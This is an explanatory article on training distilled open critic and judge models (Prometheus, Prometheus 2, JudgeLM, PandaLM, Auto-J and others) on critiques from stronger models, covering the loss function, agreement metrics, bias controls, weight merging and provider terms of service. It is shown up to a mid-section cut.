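# Training open critic and judge models on critiques written by stronger models

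## What is a distilled critic, and why train one?

A distilled critic is a language model (the student) that learns to assess other models' answers by imitating assessments written by a stronger model (the teacher). In the best-known early case, *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a student with 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, also called weights) on feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then the usual choice for grading long answers.

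Such models are in demand because machines write so much text that people cannot read most of it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a team uses a second model, the judge, to decide whether the first model's output is good. The judge may also rank systems on a benchmark or supply the reward for training a new one.

### Critics, judges and reward models

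A critic model writes a critique, a text that explains what is wrong or right in an answer. A judge model gives a verdict, either a score or a choice between two answers, and many judges write a critique first. A scalar reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns only a number. It is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the seasons that suits a ten-year-old, and a model answers, "We have seasons because the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and farther away in winter." The answer is easy to read but wrong. A critic would write that the seasons are caused by the tilt of the Earth's axis, not by its distance from the Sun. A pointwise judge scores a single answer on a scale, and might give this one 2 out of 5. A pairwise judge compares two answers, and would prefer a rival that explains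 the tilt. A reward model might score the first answer −1.3 and the rival 0.8. Only the difference between these scores is meaningful, because the scale has no fixed points.

Pointwise judging is harder than pairwise judging, as Kim and colleagues noted, because the judge has no second answer to compare with, but it is more convenient because nobody has to prepare one. A pointwise judge can still compare two answers by scoring both and choosing the one with the higher score, but the scores may tie. Kim and colleagues broke ties by adding some randomness to the scoring and repeating it until one answer won. They conceded that this made the comparison with purpose-built ranking models not quite fair.

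### How the imitation works

Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of the output its developers want. The developers collect inputs, have the teacher write a critique and a verdict for each, and train the student to reproduce that text. An invented record, laid out in the six parts that Kim and colleagues used, looks like this:

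| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Why do we have seasons? Answer for a ten-year-old. |
| Answer to assess | We have seasons because the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and farther away in winter. |
| Rubric | Does the answer give a child a correct explanation in plain words? 1: wrong and hard to follow. 2: plain, but the main explanation is wrong. 3: the main explanation is right, but parts are missing or too hard. 4: right and plain, with a small slip. 5: right, plain and complete. |
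| Reference answer | The Earth leans to one side as it goes round the Sun. When our half leans towards the Sun, the days are long and warm and we have summer. When our half leans away, we have winter. |
| Critique | The answer uses short, plain words, which suits a ten-year-old. Its explanation is wrong, though. Distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons: the Earth is in fact farthest from the Sun in early July, during the northern summer. The reference answer gives the real cause, the tilt of the Earth, and this answer leaves it out. Plain words with a wrong main explanation earn a 2. |
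| Score | 2 |

The first four parts are the input, and the critique and score are the output the student learns to produce. The reference answer is an example of what would score a 5, so the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself before grading it.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, … y_T for the tokens of the teacher's critique and score, in order. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

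L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the input and all the teacher's tokens before it. Take the word "wrong" in the second sentence of the critique. If the student gives it a probability of 0.6, it adds 0.51 to the loss; at a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Summed over the whole text and over many thousands of records, the loss falls as the student's predictions come closer to what the teacher wrote.

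Two properties of this formula matter for everything that follows. Each token counts alike, so in the record above about seventy words of critique weigh far more in the loss than the single digit of the score. And no term in the formula measures whether the critique is correct. Had the teacher overlooked the mistake about the seasons and awarded a 4, the same training would have pushed the student towards the same praise. (On-policy distillation, a later variant, has the student write the critique and the teacher supply corrections to it.)

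The loss is summed only over the critique and the score. Kim and colleagues found that their student assessed answers poorly when the loss also included the instruction. They put the critique before the score so that the score follows from the reasoning, and separated the two with a fixed marker. Without the marker, the output tended to break down. The marker also lets a program extract the score. Before this training, Llama-2-Chat, the open Meta model they started from, often gave its score in some other form, and they had to write extra rules to read it.

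### How researchers measure a judge

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a judge's verdict matches that of people or of another model. On a five-point scale it is a blunt tool, because it treats a miss by one point and a miss by four points as the same failure. Researchers therefore often report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. For people's scores hᵢ and the judge's scores jᵢ, with means h̄ and j̄, it is

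r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(jᵢ − j̄)²]

Here are five answers with invented scores. Both means are 3.

| Answer | People | Judge | People minus 3 | Judge minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 8, and the squared differences add up to 10 for the people and 10 for the judge, so r = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. Despite this high correlation, the judge gave the same score as the people on only one answer in five, an agreement of 20%. A judge that gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 to answers that people scored 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 1 and an agreement of zero. That doesn't matter if the user only wants to rank the answers, but it matters a great deal if the user has set a pass mark of 3.

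A student's correlation with its teacher also has a ceiling, because the teacher does not always give the same scores to the same responses. The student's correlation is hard to interpret without the teacher's correlation with itself. In 2023, Kim and colleagues sampled GPT-4's scores twice, and the two sets correlated at 0.835 on Flask Eval and 0.952 on MT Bench, two of their tests.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). For example, if a person and a judge each prefer the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and they agree on 80 pairs, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, which is rather modest despite the 80% agreement.

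Pairwise judges also need an order check, in which the tester shows the judge each pair twice, reversing the answers the second time, and counts how often the same answer wins. A judge that always picks the first answer would score zero, although it might agree with people on half of all pairs. Repeating items unchanged can also reveal inconsistency. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Passing such checks is necessary but proves little about quality, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cautions that stable scores from an open judge do not establish that people would agree with them.

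### Why researchers wanted open judges, and what has changed

In 2023, Kim and colleagues gave three reasons not to simply pay for GPT-4 as a judge. First, it was closed, so outsiders could not examine how it reached its verdicts, and a company with its own products to sell controlled a measurement that was supposed to be neutral. Second, OpenAI could change the version at any time, which might make earlier results impossible to reproduce. Third, it was expensive. They estimated that grading four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000, or about 12 cents for each of 16,000 verdicts if each variant came in each size. They added that some developers would not want to send their own models' outputs to OpenAI.

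They trained a special model because the open models they tried could not do this work well enough as they were. In their first experiments, even the largest of these, with 70 billion parameters, was much worse than the proprietary models at grading to a custom rubric.

That premise has weakened considerably. Researchers now routinely use general open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as judges with only a prompt. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses three such models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama3-70B and Qwen3-235B) among its six judges, alongside GPT-4o and other closed models. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) forms committees of open judges and accepts a piece of database code only when every member approves it. A team with enough hardware can run an off-the-shelf open model on its own machines, where the weights change only if the team changes them and no text has to go to an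 outside provider. This addresses the concerns about versions and privacy without distillation. It only partly addresses the concern about closed models, since the makers of open-weight models often don't release their training data.

The strongest remaining reason to train a distilled critic is cost. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversion they were checking. A model with 235 billion parameters needs powerful hardware even if its weights are open, and a small judge is much cheaper to run. But small general models judge badly. Among open models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports an accuracy of 56.8% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a pairwise test on which random guessing would get 50%. Giving the same models a reference answer raised that to 72.7%,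 with no training of the judge. So a distilled judge now has to beat both a large open model with a good prompt and a small one with a reference answer. Paying for a more expensive judge does not always help, either. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge priced at 10 to 17 times the cheapest one did not make up for a missing source document.

Distilled judges have also tended to be narrow. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that most fine-tuned open judges are inflexible and that only Prometheus 2, the successor to the 2023 model, supports a user's own criteria comparatively well. Training a distilled judge therefore makes the most sense for a team that needs many verdicts on a task that changes little.

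### What "open" covers, and what the teachers' owners allow

"Open" can refer to the weights, the training data or the code, and a release may include one without the others. Open weights let anyone run the judge and keep using the same version. Open data lets others check the teacher's critiques for mistakes that the student may have copied, and open code lets them repeat the training. Kim and colleagues released all three for Prometheus, but the teacher, GPT-4, stayed closed, so nobody outside OpenAI could trace why it wrote a given critique.

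The teacher's owner may also object. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement gives customers ownership of the output but forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. It makes exceptions for fine-tuning done through OpenAI's own services and for models meant mainly to categorise, classify or organise data, provided that the customer does not distribute those models or sell them to third parties. OpenAI's business terms of August 2023, the year of the Prometheus paper, already contained the ban and the exceptions (OpenAI, 2023). ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, dates the current business agreement to 1 January 2026, so the May 2025 wording is at least one version old. OpenAI's consumer terms of the same date still contain the ban.

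Other providers have similar rules. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using its services to train competing AI models without its express approval, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit developing models that compete with the services they cover.

It is unclear how far these clauses apply to a distilled judge, because OpenAI's agreement doesn't define "compete". A judge that only returns scores looks much like a classifier, so a company that trained one on GPT output and kept it in-house could fairly claim the exception. The company would lose that claim if it published the weights, and a critic that writes paragraphs of text is hard to describe as a classifier at all. Anyone who releases an open critic trained with a closed teacher is relying on the view that a grading model does not compete with a general assistant. That view is weaker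 when the teacher's provider also sells its assistant as a judge. A team that runs an open-weight teacher on its own machines signs none of these contracts, but has to follow the licence that came with the weights.

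## How did Prometheus turn GPT-4's feedback into an open evaluator?

In 2023, Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the data was new. They had GPT-4 write 100,000 records in the six-part layout shown above. They named the dataset the Feedback Collection and published the prompts, so anyone can see how the records were made.

### Building the Feedback Collection

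The Prometheus team began by writing 50 detailed rubrics, with each author covering qualities they thought important in a model's answers. To expand the set to 1,000, they showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics at a time, picked at random, and asked it for a new one that people in other settings or industries might find practical. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase the new rubrics so that the student model would not depend on one particular wording, and they repeated the whole cycle ten times.

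Next, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, or 20,000 in total. The team started from the rubrics because many suit only some tasks. For example, a rubric that asks whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss is no use for a maths problem. They asked GPT-4 for problems that require the quality in the rubric without revealing that a rubric exists. In the same step, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer that would earn a 5, the top score. The team wanted this answer to be as detailed as possible, unless the rubric rewarded brevity, and to resemble what a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally write. GPT-4's own way of answering therefore more or less defined the top score.

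In the last step, the team gave GPT-4 the instruction, the rubric, the reference answer and a target score, and asked for an answer that would get that score, followed by a critique explaining why. They repeated this for every score from 1 to 5. This produced five answers and five critiques per instruction, for a total of 100,000 of each. In early trials they had asked GPT-4 for all the parts at once, and the answers meant for different scores were very similar. Generating the instruction with the reference answer, and then each answer with its critique, gave better text at a lower cost.

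### What a score fixed in advance does to the data

For the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 started from a score and wrote an answer to fit it, whereas a grader normally reads an answer and then scores it. Prometheus therefore learned from examples that GPT-4 had not graded.

When GPT-4 writes the answers as well as the critiques, it can produce any number of poor and middling answers, which are otherwise hard to find. When the team took training data from FLASK, an existing set of graded answers from 15 models, the scores were skewed so heavily towards 5 that balancing them left only 30,000 of 67,500 answers. The critique is also more likely to be right about the flaw, because GPT-4 had just put it there on purpose and did not have to find it in someone else's text.

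Nothing in the procedure checked that an answer deserved its score. The team built a test set, Feedback Bench, in the same way. When GPT-4 graded the test answers for rubrics that also appeared in the training set, its scores had a correlation of 0.742 with the target scores it had been given when writing those answers. That is far below the 0.952 that GPT-4 reached against itself on MT Bench. The 7B student came closer to the targets, at 0.860, and Kim and colleagues named this mismatch as one reason why it could beat its teacher on this test. The student had learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for a given score, which is not quite the same as learning which answers deserve that score.

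The mistakes are also artificial, because GPT-4 produces them by imitating weak answers, and a real weak model may make different ones. Every critique justifies a score that was never in doubt, so the training data has no examples of a judge weighing a 3 against a 4.

In one Feedback Bench record, GPT-4's critique praises an answer for something it doesn't contain. The instruction asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that a middle school student could understand, and the rubric asks whether a non-expert could follow it. GPT-4's answer, written to match a preset score, covers chlorophyll, chloroplasts and the chemical formula for glucose. The critique gives it a 3 and rightly lists these terms as obstacles, but it also praises the answer's analogies. The answer has none, while the reference answer compares plants to little chefs, roots to straws and the pores in a leaf to little doors.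 GPT-4 may have confused the two texts, or it may have added praise because a middling score calls for some. Either way, a student model trained on such critiques learns to write similar ones.

### The choices meant to prevent bias

Kim and colleagues made 20,000 records for each score to prevent decision bias, their term for favouring certain scores. If most training records ended in a 5, the student could lower its loss by leaning towards 5 regardless of the input. With equal numbers, a default preference for any one score doesn't lower the loss.

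The Prometheus team matched the lengths of the answers because earlier researchers had found that language models acting as judges tend to favor longer ones, a habit they can learn from training data in which the good answers happen to be long. The team counted the sentences in each reference answer and told GPT-4 to write the same number for every target score, basing quality on the rubric rather than length. Most answers came out at around 200 tokens whatever their score. This addresses length bias from the training data, but not any already present in the base model, Llama-2-Chat. The team saw no preference for long answers in the finished student model, though they acknowledged that their tests included no adversarial examples to provoke one.

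The [RESULT] marker between critique and score guards against garbled output but not against bias. The team required GPT-4 to end each critique with the words "So the overall score is" and the number. The student has therefore already written a score when it reaches the marker, and it only copies that score afterwards. Any bias towards some score takes effect in the critique.

The team trained Prometheus on 1,000 rubrics so that it could judge by more than a few standards. For comparison, they trained a 13B model on the FLASK data, which has 12 broad rubrics, such as factuality and conciseness. On the Feedback Bench rubrics used to train Prometheus, this model reached a correlation of 0.482, barely above the 0.441 it had before this training, while Prometheus reached 0.861. On FLASK's own rubrics, the FLASK-trained model did better than Prometheus, 0.517 to 0.467. The two training sets differed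 in their questions and answers as well as their rubrics, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rubric variety. But it suggests that a team with one fixed set of criteria is better off training on those criteria.

### What the rubric and the reference answer contribute

Kim and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by retraining the 7B student with one input removed at a time. The table gives each version's Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores. On Feedback Bench, these are the target scores. On Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 general questions for which the team wrote its own rubrics, they are the grades GPT-4 gave to real models' answers.

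| 7B student | Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer costs about a quarter of the correlation in every column. The cost of removing the rubric depends on how far the test is from the training data: 3% on familiar rubrics, 12% on new ones and 22% on Vicuna Bench. That makes sense, because GPT-4 wrote each instruction in the Feedback Collection to fit one rubric, and a student that has seen 20 instructions per rubric can probably guess from the instruction what the grader is after. On questions from elsewhere it can't. (Removing the critique from the training text also lowered the correlation in all three columns.)

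Feedback Bench probably somewhat overstates how much the reference answer helps. GPT-4 could see the reference when it wrote the weaker answers, so an answer's distance from the reference is a direct clue to its target score. Vicuna Bench has no such clue because other models wrote its answers, and removing the reference caused a proportionally similar loss there. But GPT-4 wrote Vicuna Bench's references as well as its grades, so a student can still score better there by measuring how close an answer is to GPT-4's own.

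Kim and colleagues explained the result by splitting the judge's work into three parts: deciding what matters in this kind of task, working out roughly what a good answer would be, and comparing the given answer with that. The rubric covers the first part and the reference answer covers the second, so the judge only has to make the comparison. In the example of the seasons, it only has to notice that the reference mentions a tilt and the answer doesn't, rather than know that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons. With a reference answer, a model can therefore mark answers to a problem it couldn't solve itself.

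If that account is right, weak judges should gain most from a reference, and later evidence mostly supports this. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* compares two prompts from the same team, one with a GPT-4o reference answer and one without. With the reference, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while that of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%. But the reference helped little without clear instructions for using it. Across the paper's 11 open judges, an older prompt that included the GPT-4o reference with little advice on its use averaged 74.0%, against 73.3% when the judges wrote their own reference first. The average reached 79.1% only with a prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and assess how closely each answer matched it.

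Training can also teach a judge to make better use of a reference answer. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) measured how well judges' scores matched people's on FLASK with and without one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model not trained as a judge, the reference raised the correlation from 0.331 to 0.374. For the judge trained from that model, it raised the correlation from 0.425 to 0.545. The trained judge matched people better even without the reference, and its gain from having one was nearly three times as large.

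A judge that relies on a reference is limited by what the reference contains. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested judges on whether summaries are faithful to an article. A judge that saw only a reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552 (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad summaries, where guessing gets 0.5). A judge with neither article nor reference got 0.565, and one with the article got 0.769. On factual questions with one correct answer each, the reference raised the judge's score from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct answer there repeats the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges working from references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out, and that averaging several judges can't remove an error they all share.

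Every record in the Feedback Collection has exactly one reference answer, whether the question has one right answer or many. In the critique for the photosynthesis record, GPT-4 suggests that the answer should have opened with a simpler analogy. The rubric covers only clear language without jargon, so the suggestion seems to come from the reference answer.

### Prometheus 2: from scores to comparisons

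The first Prometheus had learned only pointwise judging. Kim and colleagues wanted its successor to also compare two answers directly, so they built a pairwise training set, the Preference Collection, from the existing Feedback Collection. Each of the Feedback Collection's 20,000 instructions came with five answers, which form ten pairs, for a total of 200,000 records. The winner of each pair was the answer with the higher target score. To prevent a preference for one position, the better answer was A in half of the records and B in the other half.

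Only the critiques were new. The team told GPT-4-1106, a later version of the teacher, which answer had won and asked it to explain why. They instructed it not to name the winner in its first sentence, but to discuss what the two answers had in common and how they differed, then announce the winner at the end. They also gave it the reference answer, but told it never to mention the reference and to write as though it had known the answer all along. The critiques therefore read as if GPT-4 had reasoned its way to a verdict that it was given at the start. A student that learns this style may sound equally sure when it has no reference answer.

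Five annotators checked 200 records. They found 99.5% of the critiques coherent with the verdict and 98.5% suited to the criterion, and in 88% of cases they preferred the new critique to the two old pointwise critiques joined together. These are good figures, but the annotators did not check whether the verdict favoured the better answer. The verdicts still depended on the 2023 target scores, and they were least secure when the two scores were adjacent, such as 3 and 4. Four of the ten pairs for each instruction have adjacent scores.

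### Merging two judges into one

The obvious way to get a judge that handles both formats is joint training, in which one model learns from both datasets. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model separately, a pointwise judge on the Feedback Collection and a pairwise judge on the Preference Collection, and then merged their weights. In its simplest form, the merge is a weighted average:

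θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d stands for the weights of the pointwise judge (the team called pointwise judging "direct assessment"), θ_p for those of the pairwise judge, and α for the pointwise judge's share. The program applies the formula to each weight separately. Suppose a weight was 0.20 in the base model, and training moved it to 0.26 in the pointwise judge and 0.16 in the pairwise judge. With α = 0.5, the merged model gets 0.21. Averaging two unrelated models would normally produce nonsense, but these judges were trained from the same base model, so a given weight plays much the same role in each.

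The team tried six merging methods and settled on DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of the changes that training made to the base model, scales up the rest to compensate, and then combines the two sets of changes. It narrowly beat the plain average, 83.32 to 82.93, on a combined score for all the tests. The published settings for the 7B model list a plain average with α = 0.5, but the method named in the text is DARE-Linear, which matches the reported scores. The model merged with task arithmetic, one of the alternatives, often returned a number when the task was to choose between A and B.

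The next table compares the training methods. The pointwise column shows the average correlation with GPT-4-1106 on three tests, and the pairwise column shows the average agreement with people's choices on three others. Mixtral 8x7B is a larger model with eight expert networks, only some of which are active for any given token.

| Method | Mistral 7B: pointwise | Mistral 7B: pairwise | Mixtral 8x7B: pointwise | Mixtral 8x7B: pairwise |
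|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 0.417 | 64.06% | 0.541 | 74.56% |
| Pointwise data only | 0.539 | 64.82% | 0.625 | 64.40% |
| Pairwise data only | – | 72.61% | – | 75.36% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.06% | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Weight merging | 0.624 | 73.50% | 0.670 | 79.15% |

At both sizes, the jointly trained model was worse at pointwise scoring than the model trained only to score, so learning to compare had interfered with scoring. Training only on scores left the larger model's pairwise accuracy ten points lower than before training. Merging avoided both losses and gave the best result in every column.

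The gain over joint training is large for pointwise scoring, but in pairwise judging the 7B model gained less than half a point, based on a single run. Joint training did better on one of the three pairwise tests, HHH Alignment, by 80.09% to 74.66%. The 7B model's FLASK score is also inconsistent, at 0.659 in this comparison and 0.617 in the main results. Using the lower figure would reduce its pointwise average to about 0.610 without changing the ranking.

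Merging can help just by averaging out the errors of individual models. To test whether this explained the gain, Kim and colleagues merged pairs of 7B judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. Two merged pointwise judges reached 0.517, below the 0.539 of a single one, and two merged pairwise judges reached 72.21%, below 72.61%. So the gain must come from combining the formats. The team also varied α, the weight on the pointwise judge, and found that 0.5 was best for pointwise scoring and 0.3 for pairwise judging. They concluded that learning to compare helps a model score more than learning to score helps it compare.

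It is still unclear why merging works better than joint training. The team's best guess was that scoring and comparing are similar enough that both skills remain when the models are averaged, but different enough to interfere when one model learns both at once. They said they could not explain the result from first principles.

Merging did not become a fixed part of the recipe either. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used both collections to build judges for many languages. When they applied the Prometheus 2 recipe to four base models, they trained on the two collections jointly for simplicity. They also changed the data in ways that address some of the weaknesses described above. For the new records, they switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher because it wrote more fluently in languages other than English. They included a reference answer in only half of the new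 pointwise records, so the student also learns to work without one. They kept five pairs per instruction instead of all ten, and only one of the five compares responses with neighbouring scores.

The choice of base model can matter more than the first Prometheus results suggested. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tried several base models and found that the choice made little difference, but all of them were relatives of Llama-2. When Pombal and colleagues replaced Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5-7B and kept the recipe the same, accuracy on general tests rose by up to 14 points, a larger gain on those tests than any of their changes to the training data produced.

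## How much of the training signal has to come from the teacher?

GPT-4 wrote everything in the Feedback Collection except the first 50 rubrics. Other open critics built in 2023 and 2024 took less from a teacher, though *SelFee* (Ye, Jo and colleagues, 2023) still used ChatGPT to write both the answers and the feedback on them. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used open models to write the answers and GPT-4 to judge them, and *PandaLM* (2023) describes a similar arrangement with a weaker teacher. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a judge called Auto-J on GPT-4 judgments, many of them first checked against people's choices. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) used no GPT-4 scores in training, and *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used critiques written by people.

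| Model | Who wrote the answers | Who wrote the critiques | Who gave the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelFee | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | No verdict apart from the critique |
| PandaLM | Several models fine-tuned in the same way | GPT-3.5 (a short reason) | GPT-3.5 |
| JudgeLM | Mostly 11 open models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Auto-J | Many different models | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with people's choices as a check on the pairwise ones |
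| Self-Judge | The model under test | Nobody | The same model, with a GPT-4 reference answer |
| Shepherd | Forum users and language models | People | No verdict apart from the critique |

### SelFee and PandaLM

Ye and colleagues built SelFee by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 178,000 examples. ChatGPT answered each question, gave feedback on its answer and then revised the answer. SelFee learned to do the same, so it mainly criticises its own answers. This data can only teach a student about mistakes that ChatGPT made and then noticed. When ChatGPT missed an error in its answer, the wrong answer went into the training data as a good one.

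The PandaLM team wanted a judge that could tell which of several fine-tuned models was best. Each training record has an instruction, sometimes with extra material, and two answers as input, and a verdict, a short reason and a reference answer as output. According to Zhu and colleagues, the teacher for the training set was GPT-3.5. The team prompted the teacher to consider correctness, conciseness, clarity, completeness, formality and how well each answer followed the instruction.

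The student names the winner before it writes its reason and reference answer, so neither can influence its verdict. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wants an email telling the family about Thanksgiving flights. PandaLM picks the first answer, gives an eleven-word reason and then writes a reference answer that starts by copying the first answer almost word for word. The human label was for the second answer.

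### JudgeLM and the effect of more judgments

Zhu and colleagues took 105,000 questions from existing instruction datasets and had 11 open models answer them. For each question, they picked two answers at random, sometimes including the dataset's own reference answer, and asked GPT-4 to score both and explain the scores, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. GPT-4 gave different scores for most pairs when it had the reference. The 100,000 training examples cost about $4,000, or four cents each.

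The students started from Vicuna, an open chat model, in three sizes. To measure the effects of data and model size, the team trained each size on 3,500 to 100,000 examples, without the refinements they added later. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 held-out questions on which each student's verdict matched GPT-4's.

| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.87 | 80.61 | 85.38 |
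| 10,000 | 78.89 | 83.19 | 87.49 |
| 30,000 | 81.43 | 84.39 | 88.84 |
| 100,000 | 83.71 | 85.87 | 90.06 |

The student's size mattered more than the amount of training data. The 33B student trained on 3,500 examples beat the 7B student trained on 100,000. At four cents an example, the GPT-4 judgments cost about $140 for the 33B student and $4,000 for the 7B student. But that cost is paid once, while a larger student costs more every time it runs. On the same eight-GPU machine, the 33B student took 15 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs and the 7B student took three.

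More data helped students of every size, with diminishing returns. Going from 3,500 to 100,000 examples cut the 7B and 33B students' disagreements with GPT-4 by about a third, and the 13B student's by just over a quarter. Agreement was still improving at 100,000 examples, and Zhu and colleagues named the cost of data as the limit on going further.

These figures measure how well the students copied GPT-4, on questions from the same datasets and answers from the same 11 models as in training. The team checked and corrected the held-out verdicts by hand, but still described them as GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on only 85.82% of pairs when the team reversed the order of the answers, so some of the verdicts the students were matching depended on which answer came first. Larger students also did better on PandaLM's test set, where agreement with human labels rose from 65.07% for the finished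 7B judge to 75.18% for the 33B one.

JudgeLM, like PandaLM, writes its scores before its reasons, so a user who only needs verdicts can stop it early. This is why the 7B judge took three minutes, compared with 50 when it also wrote out its reasons. Putting the reasons first gave almost the same agreement (75.54%, against 75.87% with scores first, both with 3,500 examples) but reduced the preference for the first answer.

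A student trained without reference answers did worse when given one at test time, with its agreement falling from 75.87% to 73.09%. Zhu and colleagues solved this by mixing training examples with and without references, a method they named reference drop. The resulting judge reached 76.86% agreement without a reference and 80.35% with one.

### How Li and colleagues built Auto-J

Li and colleagues started from public datasets in which people had compared two models' answers to the same question. Of the 3,436 pairwise training examples, 2,801 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see two answers and vote for the better one. The team defined 58 scenarios, such as planning, chitchat and code generation, and wrote 332 criteria for them by hand. Some of the twelve criteria for planning are specific to plans, such as whether the steps are realistic, and others apply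 to most tasks, such as accuracy.

A classifier sorted the questions into scenarios, and GPT-4 compared the two answers to each question, given the scenario's criteria. The classifier was right on 72.55% of its test questions, so GPT-4 probably received the wrong criteria for a fair number of questions. The prompt told GPT-4 to mention only the criteria that separated the answers, add any other factors that did, and finish with a decision. The team discarded judgments that contradicted the human label or that a program could not convert to the standard layout. They stopped at 100 examples per scenario. Twenty-two scenarios, including the catch-all "others", reached that number, while code simplification had one example.

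#### Why the student never sees the criteria

In early trials the team also put the criteria in the student's input, and the student often just paraphrased them. They therefore removed the criteria from the input but left GPT-4's judgments unchanged. In the training formula given earlier, the criteria shape the target text y but do not appear in the input x, so the student can lower its loss only by learning which considerations GPT-4 would raise for that kind of question.

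Auto-J did learn, to some extent, to apply criteria that are not in its input. In the Thanksgiving email example, it organises its critique under purpose, tone, body, personalization and information richness, and the last of these is the name of one of the team's general criteria. The drawback is that Auto-J was not trained to use criteria that a user supplies, whereas Prometheus was, because its input includes a rubric.

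#### Two critiques merged into one

Li and colleagues used a different procedure for the 960 single-answer examples, because GPT-4 did worse on them when it had the criteria, which it followed too closely. They had GPT-4 write one critique with the criteria and one without, then combine the two and give a score from 1 to 10.

In one example, a user asks for a five-day trip to France and the answer covers only four days. Both critiques mention the missing day. The critique written without criteria adds that the Riviera is a long way from Paris for the outing planned for day 4. The critique written with criteria notes that the plan has no timetable or budget. The merged critique includes all of these points and gives the plan a 5.

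The prompt for the first two critiques asked only for shortcomings, and the scores are low, with just 34 of the 960 at 7 or higher. Kim and colleagues had trained Prometheus on equal numbers of examples at every score to prevent this kind of skew. Li and colleagues had Auto-J grade 53 models on AlpacaEval, a public set of test instructions, and the models' average scores all fell between 4.29 and 5.69.

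#### Swapping the answers

For each pairwise example, the team added a copy with the two answers in reverse order and "Response 1" and "Response 2" swapped throughout the critique. This doubled the pairwise data to 6,872 examples. They also duplicated the single-answer examples, to 1,920, to keep the same balance between the two formats.

The swapped copies require no extra GPT-4 calls, and they teach the student to pick the same answer in either order, which GPT-4 does not do reliably. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of swapping on their 7B student with 3,500 examples. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed order rose from 73.45% to 78.89%, and agreement with GPT-4 also rose slightly. The finished 33B JudgeLM, with swapping and the reference training, reached 91.36% on this check, above GPT-4's 85.82%, but it agreed with GPT-4 one percentage point less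 often than the plain 33B student.

### What a human label can check

The filter is good at catching one kind of error, where GPT-4 chooses a different winner from the person who voted. Suppose GPT-4 picks the wrong answer in 25 of 100 pairs and the voters in 10, with no ties. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 67.5 pairs and both wrong on 2.5. The filter keeps these 70 pairs, and the share of wrong verdicts falls from 25% to 3.6%.

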